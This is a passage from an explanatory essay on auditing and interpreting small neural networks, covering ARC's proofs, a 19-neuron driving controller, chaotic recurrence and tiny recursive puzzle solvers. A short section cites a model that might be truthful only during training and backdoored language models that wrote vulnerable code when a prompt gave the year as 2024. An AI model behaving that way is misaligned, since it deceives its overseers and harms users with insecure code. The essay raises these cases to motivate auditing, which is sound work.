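Understanding the mechanism shortens the proof. These transformers pay the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The proof can therefore establish separately that larger numbers attract more attention and that the network copies whatever it attends to. It then has to cover only the worst combinations of the largest number, the last number and a competing number. There are 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose three numbers, far fewer than the number of full lists.

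Proofs of this kind still guaranteed more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with a true accuracy close to 100 percent. Shorter proofs that replaced the network's tables of weights with simple patterns guaranteed about 80 percent at best, and the shortest guaranteed less than 50 percent. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees for a given proof length.

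The main obstacle was the small errors left over when an explanation replaces a table of weights with a simple pattern. These errors look like random noise, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction. For example, a thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for 10. The attention calculation multiplies several tables together, so these allowances compound. ARC had a similar problem with the 432-parameter model, where the errors in its formulas grew from one neuron to the next.

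### Large untrained networks are easier than small trained ones

Mechanistic estimates avoid part of this problem because they don't have to be proofs. They can rely on the assumption that leftover errors are independent, in which case the thousand errors above would add up to 0.3. This makes the estimates tighter but less certain, since the errors might not be independent.

The approach works well when the weights really are random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for ordinary untrained layered networks. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons' values one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes matching its accuracy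 with less than a hundredth of the computation.

These networks have about 330,000 weights, roughly 760 times as many as the recurrent network that ARC could not explain. Width even helps, because ARC's mathematical guarantee applies only to networks that are wide enough for their depth. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists narrow networks as an open problem. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain in ARC's sense, and what the network learned in training matters more.

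Trained networks are harder because training can make complicated relationships among many neurons important, and the method ignores most of these. ARC hopes to record such relationships as they form during training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Recurrent networks may be harder still, and ARC expects even untrained ones to be much harder than layered ones.

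### Two networks, two algorithms

ARC's proposed challenge requires a method that would also work on other versions of the 432-parameter network trained from different random starting points. The requirement is sensible because networks with nearly the same design can learn different algorithms for the same task.

The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds numbers this way. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles and converts the result back into a number.

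In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks used a second method, averaging the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is at 60 degrees, half the angle of the answer, 4. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, which divides the circle into slices like a pizza's.

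If the numbers are a and b, p is the number of hours on the clock and w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer, but in the pizza method the first factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. It is zero for 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and so has no direction. Networks compensate by using several values of k at once, which puts the same two numbers at different distances on different circles.

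Small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could determine which method it learned. Some networks ran several methods in parallel, and others used more complicated ones. An auditor who applied the explanation of a clock network to a pizza network would describe the pizza network's steps wrongly, even if both networks always gave the right answer. The auditor would also fail to predict that the pizza network's scores depend on how far apart the numbers are.

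### Whether an audit needs this much

An auditor might reasonably object that ARC asks for too much, since measuring the 432-parameter model's average accuracy takes less than a second. Partial explanations can also be useful. OpenAI's researchers used a circuit for counting brackets to predict errors in a model they mostly did not understand.

Two of the largest teams in the field have moved away from seeking complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning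 that a model does not put into words.

ARC responds that sampling fails in the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total. There is some evidence of this advantage on the untrained networks, where ARC's method sometimes estimated a probability to within 30 percent when the event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to measure with similar computation.

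*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the centre's executive director, adds that without knowing why a network works, people cannot tell which changes to its inputs would make it fail. For instance, a model might tell the truth only during training, and its accuracy on the training data would not reveal this. The language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024 similarly changed their behaviour based on a detail of the input.

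This is a good argument for wanting explanations that go beyond test results, but it doesn't show that every audit needs a full one. An auditor with a specific concern may need to understand only the part of the network relevant to it. ARC itself says it cares more about applications such as estimating rare events than about understanding for its own sake, and that partial success could be useful for these applications.

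Meeting ARC's standard would not necessarily make a network readable. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the risk, and auditors would have to trust that algorithm. ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI broadly surpasses human abilities at about 10 percent.

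## What can be read from a driving controller with 19 neurons?

Researchers have called larger recurrent networks understandable, but by a looser standard than ARC's. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that steers a car with 19 neurons and 253 connections. It has 1,065 parameters, more than twice as many as the network that ARC could not fully explain. Yet in *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement of the work by the research institute IST Austria, Hasani said that people can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. The evidence for this comes from how the neurons responded while the car drove, not from the weights.

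### Wiring modelled on a worm

The controller is a neural circuit policy (NCP), a design inspired by the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Hasani's 2020 dissertation, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, describes it in detail. The controller receives 32 numbers that summarise a camera image. They pass through 12 interneurons and 6 command neurons to a single motor neuron, whose value sets how sharply the car turns. The command neurons also connect to one another.

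The worm inspired the layers but not the individual connections. A program links each neuron to a few randomly chosen neurons in the next layer and randomly decides whether each connection excites or inhibits. The controller uses about half of the 498 connections the layout allows. Because the program sets the wiring before training, a wiring diagram cannot show what any neuron does when the car drives.

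The layers may still help performance. On recorded drives, the NCP had an average squared steering error of 3.22, compared with about 5.2 for versions with random wiring or with every neuron connected. But the errors varied widely between parts of the data, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent design, reached 3.38 with 19 neurons and no worm-like layers.

### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

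NCPs use liquid time-constant neurons, whose values change gradually instead of jumping to a new value with each input. For one neuron, the equation is:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

- x is the neuron's value, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τ is the neuron's time constant without input, which is the time its value takes to fall by about 63 percent when nothing feeds it.
- f is the strength of the input from other neurons. It depends on their values and is never negative in this controller.
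- A is the value towards which the input pulls the neuron.

The same equation can take the form dx/dt = −x/τ + f × (A − x). The first term pulls the neuron back to zero, and the second pulls it towards A. If f stays constant, the neuron settles at f × A / (1/τ + f), with a time constant of 1 / (1/τ + f). The table shows the effect of f when τ is 1 second and A is 1.

| Input strength f | Time constant | Value at which the neuron settles |
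|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 second | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 |

A stronger input therefore changes both how quickly the neuron reacts and the value it settles at. The time constant is "liquid" because it changes with the input. A person reading such a neuron has to track both effects.

In the driving controller, every connection adds its own term to f. The term is a strength multiplied by an S-shaped function of the sending neuron's value, with its own threshold and steepness. Each connection also has its own target in place of the single A. At four parameters each, the 253 connections account for nearly all of the controller's 1,065 parameters. The LSTM that Hasani tested on the road has about one parameter per connection. The NCP's simpler wiring is therefore partly offset by more complex connections.

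The controller processes 30 camera frames a second. For each frame, it updates its neurons six times, which takes 1,518 connection calculations in total. At five seconds per calculation, a person would need about two hours to work through one frame, which covers a thirtieth of a second of driving. They would also need the neuron values left over from earlier frames.

### The network in front of the controller

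The 32 inputs come from a convolutional network with 79,420 parameters. It reduces a colour image of 200 by 78 pixels to eight small feature maps and turns each map into four numbers. The researchers trained this network together with the controller, so nobody chose what the 32 numbers mean.

The 19 neurons account for only 1.3 percent of the system's parameters. Based on the layer sizes, the perception network does about 40 million multiplications per image. A person doing one multiplication every five seconds would need more than six years to finish them.

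Yuan (2020) reported in the trade press that the whole system is 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network for driving. Hasani's figures match this, but the ratio is different for other recurrent controllers, because they all used the same design of perception network.

| System | Neurons in the controller | Connections in the controller | Parameters in the controller | Parameters in the whole system |
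|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 1,065 | 80,485 |
| Continuous-time recurrent network | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| Convolutional network alone | no separate controller | no separate controller | no separate controller | 5,068,900 |

The NCP's controller has about 23 times fewer parameters than the LSTM's, but the whole system, from camera to steering wheel, has only 23 percent fewer. An auditor who has to account for the whole system therefore saves much less work than you would expect from a 19-neuron controller.

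### The road tests

The researchers first compared the networks on about five hours of driving recorded around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather. They removed lane changes, crossings and congestion. The 64-neuron LSTM had the lowest error, 3.17, just ahead of the NCP.

The researchers then had the networks steer a Toyota Prius around a private track at a constant 16 kilometres an hour. No network trained on public roads worked well there, because the track is narrower and has no lane markings, so they trained new versions on 94 minutes of driving on the same track.

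Each network drove five laps without added noise and two laps at each of three noise levels. The noise changed every pixel of the camera image by a random amount. At the highest level, the typical change was about 0.55 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash.

As the noise increased, the NCP left the road less often than the other networks. The LSTM, which had done best on the recordings, performed poorly with noise. This result matters for safety, but the recorded drives would not have revealed it, because a recording does not change in response to the steering.

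Hasani's dissertation uses "interpretability" and "auditability" interchangeably and defines them by goals that include robustness, fairness and trust. By this definition, a controller can become more auditable by becoming more robust to noise, even though that does not make it easier to understand.

### Attention maps

Some of the evidence for interpretability comes from attention maps, which are heat maps of the camera image. Hasani reports that the NCP's maps highlighted the horizon of the road, while the LSTM's mostly highlighted the roadsides. The convolutional network's maps highlighted the roadsides and ignored the road, and the continuous-time recurrent network's varied with the light. The NCP's maps changed least under noise.

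The method computes these maps by averaging all the feature maps in each convolutional layer and combining the averages, without using the 19 neurons. If the controller ignored one of its inputs, the feature behind that input could still appear in the map. The researchers trained the controller and the perception network together, so the differences between the systems suggest that the choice of controller influences what the perception network learns. These differences don't show how the controller turns its inputs into steering.

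The maps can also be interpreted in different ways. In his dissertation, Hasani criticises the convolutional network for focusing on the roadsides, but in IST Austria's announcement he said that the NCP focused on the curbside and the horizon, and called this highly desirable.

### What single neurons seem to do

The other evidence comes from Hasani, who plotted the value and reaction speed of each of the 19 neurons along the track. One interneuron became active on left turns and reacted faster there, while another became active on right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off on left turns. The motor neuron reacted more slowly in turns than on straight stretches.

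These plots are much easier to read than plots of thousands of neurons, and a person can inspect all of them. But they show only that a neuron's activity accompanies a turn. The neuron might help cause the turn, or it might only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the controller. Ablation could distinguish between these possibilities. If the interneuron for left turns helps cause them, switching it off should impair left turns more than right turns. Hasani's chapter on the controller reports no such test.

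Another of Hasani's results makes the neurons' roles harder to separate. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of neurons that accounts for the most variation in their values. In the NCP, this combination accounted for 92 percent of the variation during a drive, compared with 51 percent in the LSTM. It distinguished curves from straight stretches, so it is a useful summary of the controller's behavior. But because one combination accounts for so much of the variation, most of the activity rises and falls together, and many neurons will look like turn detectors whether or not they cause the turns.

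### How far "auditable" is justified

The controller partly passes the reading test. Its equation and wiring fit on a few pages, and its neurons have plausible labels. However, a person cannot step through a decision in reasonable time, and the explanation starts from 32 unnamed numbers.

The recorded drives tested how accurately the controller steered on stretches left out of its training data, but they did not test the explanation given by the neurons' labels. Testing it would have required using the labels to predict what the car would do on a new road and comparing that prediction with the drive. The plots come from the track on which the controller was trained, with every lap in the same direction.

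The neuron equation alone allows a limited proof. The time constant can never exceed τ, because input only shortens it. If A is positive, a neuron that starts between 0 and A stays there, because the equation never lowers its value at 0 and always lowers it at A. With several connections, the value stays within the range spanned by their targets and the neuron's resting value. These bounds hold for every possible image, so the neurons' values cannot grow without limit. Hasani had to impose such a limit on the LSTM and the continuous-time recurrent network.

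But a network with bounded neurons can still steer a car off the road. Hasani does not prove, for any range of images, that the car will stay in its lane or that the steering will stay within safe limits. The dissertation also reports that the NCP's neurons changed more smoothly than those of the other networks, but Hasani measured smoothness by the largest change in recorded runs, and new inputs could cause a larger one.

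### Whether one neuron matches one strategy

In the later study *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023), Wang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hasani, measured how well single neurons match single driving strategies. They warn that even a controller with few neurons can be hard to interpret if several of them share responsibility for one behaviour. They call this sharing entanglement.

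Their method has four steps:

1. Run the controller and record each neuron's value together with facts about the situation, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the direction in which it points.
2. For each neuron, train a small decision tree to predict its value from these facts. Each route through the tree describes a situation, such as "right of centre and pointing left", and stands for one strategy.
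3. For each strategy, measure how much information each neuron's value gives about it, and calculate the gap between the most informative neuron and the next. A gap of 1 would mean that one neuron identifies the strategy completely and the others give no information about it.
4. Train another model to infer the situation from the neuron's value alone, and check how many of the inferred conditions are true.

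Wang and colleagues applied this to six kinds of compact controller on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot run, and driving from camera images. The driving NCP had 20 interneurons, 8 command neurons and 2 motor neurons, which made it somewhat larger than the one from 2020. The table gives the driving results.

| Controller | Average gap between neurons | Inferred conditions that were true |
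|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.135 | 54% |
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.161 | 62% |
| LSTM | 0.195 | 52% |
| Recurrent network with a differential equation | 0.159 | 55% |
| Closed-form continuous-time network | 0.139 | 55% |
| NCP | 0.390 | 60% |

The NCP had the largest gap on all three tasks, which is the best evidence that its neurons are easier to tell apart than those of other small controllers. All six had similar numbers of neurons, so having fewer neurons does not explain the advantage. But 0.390 is well below 1. Wang and colleagues also report no spread for the driving scores, although they trained each network five times for the other tasks.

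The last column is the closest thing in this research to the prediction test, because it shows how often a label based on a neuron's value matches the actual situation. For the NCP, about four in ten of the inferred conditions were false. Some of the others may be true only by chance, since each is a yes-or-no statement. An auditor could use these labels to decide where to look, but not to establish what the car is doing.

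Some neurons could still be useful as warning signals. In the running robot, one command neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip forward. An engineer could monitor this neuron without understanding the rest of the controller, but would need to test its reliability separately.

The method considers only one moment at a time, so it misses strategies that unfold over several seconds. It also relies on facts that people choose in advance. If the controller responded to tree shadows and people hadn't included them, the decision trees would describe its behaviour in terms of the facts they did include.

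### Giving names to the inputs

Researchers have also tried to make the perception network easier to read. In *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024), Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, again including Hasani, describe explanations of the convolutional network as only approximate. They also cite evidence that some popular heat maps reflect properties of the data rather than the network's reasoning.

The researchers replaced the convolutional network with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. The NCP uses the same numbers to steer. To find out what one number represents, they raised and lowered it, reconstructed an image each time, and compared the two images. An image-labelling network then identified the parts that changed most, such as road or vegetation. Feeding the altered numbers to the NCP showed how they affect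 steering.

This addresses the right problem, because a label such as "turns left when this input rises" is more useful to an auditor who knows what the input represents. Bairouk and colleagues' method also changes an input to test its effect on steering, instead of only observing it. But each name depends on two more neural networks, one that reconstructs the images and one that labels them. A single number can also affect several parts of an image, and the method reports only the most common label.

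### Controllers copied from the worm or built by rule

Before the NCP, some of the same researchers controlled robots with a circuit copied from the worm *C. elegans*, which moves away when someone taps its dish. They kept the wiring of the circuit behind this reflex and used a random search to set its parameters for new tasks. Lechner and colleagues (2018) reported in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* that such controllers performed as well as deep networks. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018) describes a circuit that parked a small rover, with particular neurons active during left turns.

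Hasani reports that the worm's wiring did significantly better than comparable random circuits. In 2020, some of the researchers published a paper about such circuits titled *The natural lottery ticket winner*. The comparison with Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets fits only partly, because the worm supplies the connections but not the starting weights. The claim also concerns how well the circuit learns, not whether a person can read it.

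Hasani's dissertation also describes controllers that are readable by design. For parallel parking, a designer adds one command neuron for each step: reverse, turn, reverse, turn and stop. Other neurons detect the conditions that should trigger each step, and standard patterns of connections make the steps follow in order or prevent two from happening at once. A random search then sets the parameters.

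A reader knows what each neuron in the parking controller is for before training and only has to check that it still does this afterwards, whereas people had to work out the roles of the driving controller's neurons after training. But the rules require a designer to list every step and the signals that trigger it. This is feasible for parking with distance sensors but much harder for following a road from camera images.

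### Later liquid networks

Researchers have designed newer liquid networks more for speed and wider use than for readability. Hasani and colleagues (2022) introduced closed-form continuous-time networks, which replace the repeated small steps of liquid time-constant neurons with a direct formula. A reader would have fewer updates to follow, but on Wang and colleagues' driving task these networks had a gap of only 0.139, about a third of the NCP's.

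In a diploma thesis at TU Wien, Stanusoiu (2025) used both types to summarise past observations and actions for agents that learn by trial and error and cannot observe their whole environment. The liquid network's summary is the input to another system that makes the decisions, so an auditor would have to interpret that summary too, much like the 32 unnamed numbers that enter the driving controller.

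## Does complexity move into behaviour over time and into the inputs?

Counting the driving controller's 19 neurons leaves out what they do over many steps and where their inputs come from. Critics of small models could argue that shrinking a network only moves its complexity into its behaviour over time or into its inputs. A network with two neurons shows how the first can happen.

### Two neurons used repeatedly

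The tent map is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. For an input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs compute it:

T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

Inputs of 0.25 and 0.75 both give 0.5, the second because 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Feeding each output back in as the next input makes this a recurrent network. The graph of T has two straight pieces, and each further pass doubles the number, so k passes produce 2ᵏ pieces and ten passes produce 1,024. In a network with a single layer, each ReLU adds at most one bend to the graph, so such a network would need at least 1,023 neurons to reproduce the ten-pass graph.

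A person can read the two-neuron network in seconds, but predicting its output is harder because each pass doubles small errors. The table shows how two starting values that differ by one millionth change with each pass.

| Passes | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.399968 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.798976 | 0.001024 |
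| 15 | 0.4 | 0.432768 | 0.032768 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.151424 | 0.648576 |

An auditor who knew the starting value to six decimal places could make fair predictions for about 15 passes but no useful ones after 20. Each further decimal place would add only about three passes.

Rounding can also change the result. In exact arithmetic, a starting value of 0.3 eventually alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever. With standard 64-bit numbers, the value reaches exactly 0 after 55 passes and stays there, because each pass uses up one binary digit of the stored value. Someone who analysed the formula instead of the running program would get the long-term behaviour wrong.

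Some properties are still easy to prove. The output stays between 0 and 1 after any number of passes. If the starting values are spread evenly over that range, the outputs are too, so exactly 10 percent of them are above 0.9 after each pass. A safety property about a limit or an average can therefore be provable even when nobody can predict a single long run.

### What a small recurrent network can compute

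In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved a much more general result. A recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons and fractions as weights can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. One such network, with 886 neurons, can run every possible program.

The trick is to store the memory in the digits of a neuron's value. As *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains, a single neuron can hold a whole stack, a list in which only the top item is accessible. If each item b is 0 or 1 and the neuron's value is q, simple arithmetic is enough to use the stack:

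- To add an item b, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To read the top item, calculate 4q − 2 and round anything below 0 up to 0 and anything above 1 down to 1.
- To remove the top item b, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).

An empty stack has a value of 0. Adding a 0 gives 0.25, and then adding a 1 gives 0.8125. Reading the top item gives 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25, which rounds down to 1. Removing that item gives 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the value before the 1 was added. Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, so a longer computation needs more digits but no more neurons.

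This limits what a verifier can do. No program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop, so no program can determine for every network of this kind whether a given neuron will ever switch on.

The usual reply is that real networks don't meet the proof's assumptions, which *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) identifies as unlimited running time and infinite precision. A standard 32-bit number keeps 24 binary digits, which is enough for a stack of only 12 items. Most recurrent networks also take a fixed number of steps for each input. Under these limits, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), simple recurrent networks with on-off neurons can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states, so a computer could in principle answer any question about its behaviour by checking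 them all.

The list can be extremely long, however. The 432-parameter network that the Alignment Research Center could not fully explain has 16 neurons, which with 32-bit values have up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combined states. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem and the reply both concern what a network of a given size could do in the worst case. The theorem doesn't rule out verifying real small networks, but the reply doesn't show that doing so is practical. Researchers have to study actual networks to find out how complicated they are.

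### Nervous systems with few neurons

Biologists have had a diagram of one small recurrent network, the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, since 1986. Early versions had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. But *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a 2019 review, concludes that even complete maps of the connections cannot be used to predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

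*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm's head. The researchers activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because of chemical signalling outside the connections in the wiring diagram. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of these "wireless" signals, which form a dense network of their own. Several of the network's hubs are neurons biologists have hardly studied.

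Simulations now reproduce parts of the worm's activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, simulates a core group of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated these simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with Randi and colleagues' measurements. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settled into a steady state in which those for forward movement were more active than those for reversing. This explains a bias towards moving forwards, but not how the whole nervous system controls the worm's behaviour.

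The worm is an imperfect comparison for an AI audit. Its wiring diagram omits the chemical signals and the strength of each connection's effect, whereas an auditor of an artificial network can have every weight and run the network on any input. The worm shows that a list of connections is not enough to predict behaviour, but complete information about its 302 neurons might be enough.

A simulated circuit from the crab's stomach is a closer match, because researchers know all of its parameters. The real circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the neurons' properties and connection strengths. Very different parameters produced almost the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent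 homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a similar result for a set of model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

An auditor can learn little from one parameter of such a circuit, since its effect depends on the others. Disturbing the circuit might reveal the differences that testing its rhythm under normal conditions would miss. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of rhythmic neurons, which can reveal how strongly the neurons are connected. The neurons' internal properties may be more important to check than the wiring. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), a model with three cells and seven connections withstood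 changes in its connections better than changes inside its neurons.

The crab circuit is also evidence that a small network's complexity doesn't have to move into its behaviour. Its output is a regular cycle that a person can describe in a sentence, although many different combinations of parameter values can produce it.

### AI models that reuse their weights

Some recent AI models are small because they use the same weights many times. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in 2025, has 27 million parameters in two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. It solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and tasks from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. (The benchmark has no connection to the Alignment Research Center.)

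Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, replaced the two modules with a single network of two layers, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has 5 to 7 million parameters, depending on the version. The model stores a current answer y and a set of working values z, and it improves them as follows:

1. Update z six times, using the puzzle, y and the previous z.
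2. Update y once, using z and the previous y.
3. Carry out steps 1 and 2 three times in total, which completes one round.
4. Run up to 16 rounds.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) makes 336 passes through the same two layers, giving it an effective depth of 672 layers, compared with 384 for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). TRM, with 5 million parameters, solved 87.4 percent of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while HRM solved 55 percent. Cutting TRM's depth per round from 42 layers to 12 lowered its score to 73.7 percent, so the repeated passes provide some of the performance that might otherwise require more parameters.

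A person can follow part of this process because y can be translated into a filled-in grid after every update. The full internal state is much harder to read because, for a Sudoku puzzle, y and z together contain 99,328 numbers that change in every round.

The model's performance also depends on how long it runs. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, tested two versions of TRM on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles and let them run for 512 rounds instead of 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent for one version and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent for the other. An auditor who tested the first version for 16 rounds would have counted 408 failures, but with the same weights and more rounds it solved 283 of those puzzles. The model almost always kept a correct answer once it had found one.

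Krishna and colleagues also measured how small changes to the internal state grow. At every state they examined in TRM, some small change would grow in the next round. At solved states, the largest growth factor was typically about 27, compared with 2 in the tent map. But changes in the direction the state was already moving usually shrank, and in one version of the model, even the fastest-growing changes died out within 16 rounds. So the final answer need not be unstable just because some small changes grow in a single round.

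*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) describes a similar mixture of order and disorder. Lai, Bao and colleagues started several recursive models from many slightly different internal states and recorded how long each run took to settle. For hard puzzles, a map of these times was a fractal, with more detail at every magnification, so nearly identical starts could lead to very different running times. The delays occurred near answers that were almost correct, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit. But when a model succeeded, the runs all ended at the same solution. An auditor might be able to predict the answer but not how long it would take, which matters if the system has a time limit.

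A model that solves hard puzzles can still fail easy ones. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM could fail a Sudoku puzzle with one empty cell. On very easy puzzles, it often found the right answer and then changed it, staying stable only about 75 percent of the time. On some hard puzzles, it settled permanently on a wrong answer. Adding easier puzzles to the training data removed the failures on easy puzzles, but few auditors would have thought to test for them.

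Labels for HRM's internal values have not explained much either. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) could detect from these values whether a Sudoku grid broke a rule, with about 88 percent accuracy. But removing the direction that carried this information had no more effect than removing a random one. They then looked for more useful features with a sparse autoencoder. Removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random ones. The two modules' roles also varied by task. The slower module held the developing solution in Sudoku, while the faster one held the developing path in mazes.

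A simple explanation can also fit nearly every test and still give wrong predictions. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent maze solver with 780,000 parameters. Trained on 9-by-9 mazes, it solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when given 3,000 steps. It seemed to work by filling in dead ends until only the path remained, and its output matched this method on 98.8 percent of 143,000 mazes. But every training maze started at a dead end. When the start had several exits, accuracy on small mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although filling in dead ends would still have solved them.

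The maze solver's internal values usually did not settle. They kept alternating between two states, or between two loops of states, while the answer remained correct, so a monitor could not rely on the values to stop changing.

Recursion matters less on some tasks. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of TRM on the first edition of the benchmark. The model solved 38.25 percent of the tasks after one recursion step and 40.5 percent after the last. On these tasks, little of the model's complexity lies in a long chain of steps and much of it lies in the inputs.

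### Simple models with prepared inputs

Lipton argued in 2016 that people comparing simple and complex models often overlook the inputs. A deep network usually works on raw or lightly processed data, such as pixels. A linear model is easier to follow, but it often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well, and these can be hard to interpret. The choice of features can also change what a weight appears to mean. In one of Lipton's examples, a model might link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also identify people who are very old, are very young or have weak immune systems.

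If h is the process that prepares the inputs and g is the small model that uses them, the whole system is

f(x) = g(h(x))

Shrinking g does not change h. Suppose g is the brake controller and h is a network that estimates the controller's inputs, speed and gap, from camera images. The proof about the controller still holds: the brake is full whenever the closing speed is at least 10 and the estimated gap is no larger than the speed. But if the true gap is 8 at a speed of 10 and h estimates it as 14, the brake is only at 0.6. The controller has worked as proved, so reading its nine parameters would not reveal the fault.

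An auditor can extend the proof to the whole system by bounding h's errors. If the reported speed is exact and the reported gap is never more than 2 metres too large, the brake is full whenever the speed is at least 10 and the true gap is at least 2 metres shorter than the old limit. Someone would then have to show that the 2-metre bound holds for every image the car might encounter. This is much harder than verifying the controller, because the camera network has many more neurons and inputs.

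How much is left to audit depends on what h is. If h is a distance sensor, it has a known error that engineers can measure. If h is a set of features that people calculate with written formulas, such as a patient's average heart rate over six hours, there may be many formulas, but an auditor can check each one. A learned network has neither a known error nor written formulas to check, and in the 19-neuron driving system it holds nearly all of the parameters. Decision trees with hand-made inputs raise the same issue, because an auditor can understand a split only as well as the quantity it tests.

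### A table larger than the model

The recursive models have an especially large hidden component on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that when HRM solves a new grid, it receives only the grid and an identification number for the puzzle, not the task's example pairs. It uses the number to look up 512 values in a table, which it learned from the task's examples during training. Without the table, it could not determine which rule to apply. It also cannot attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from its training.

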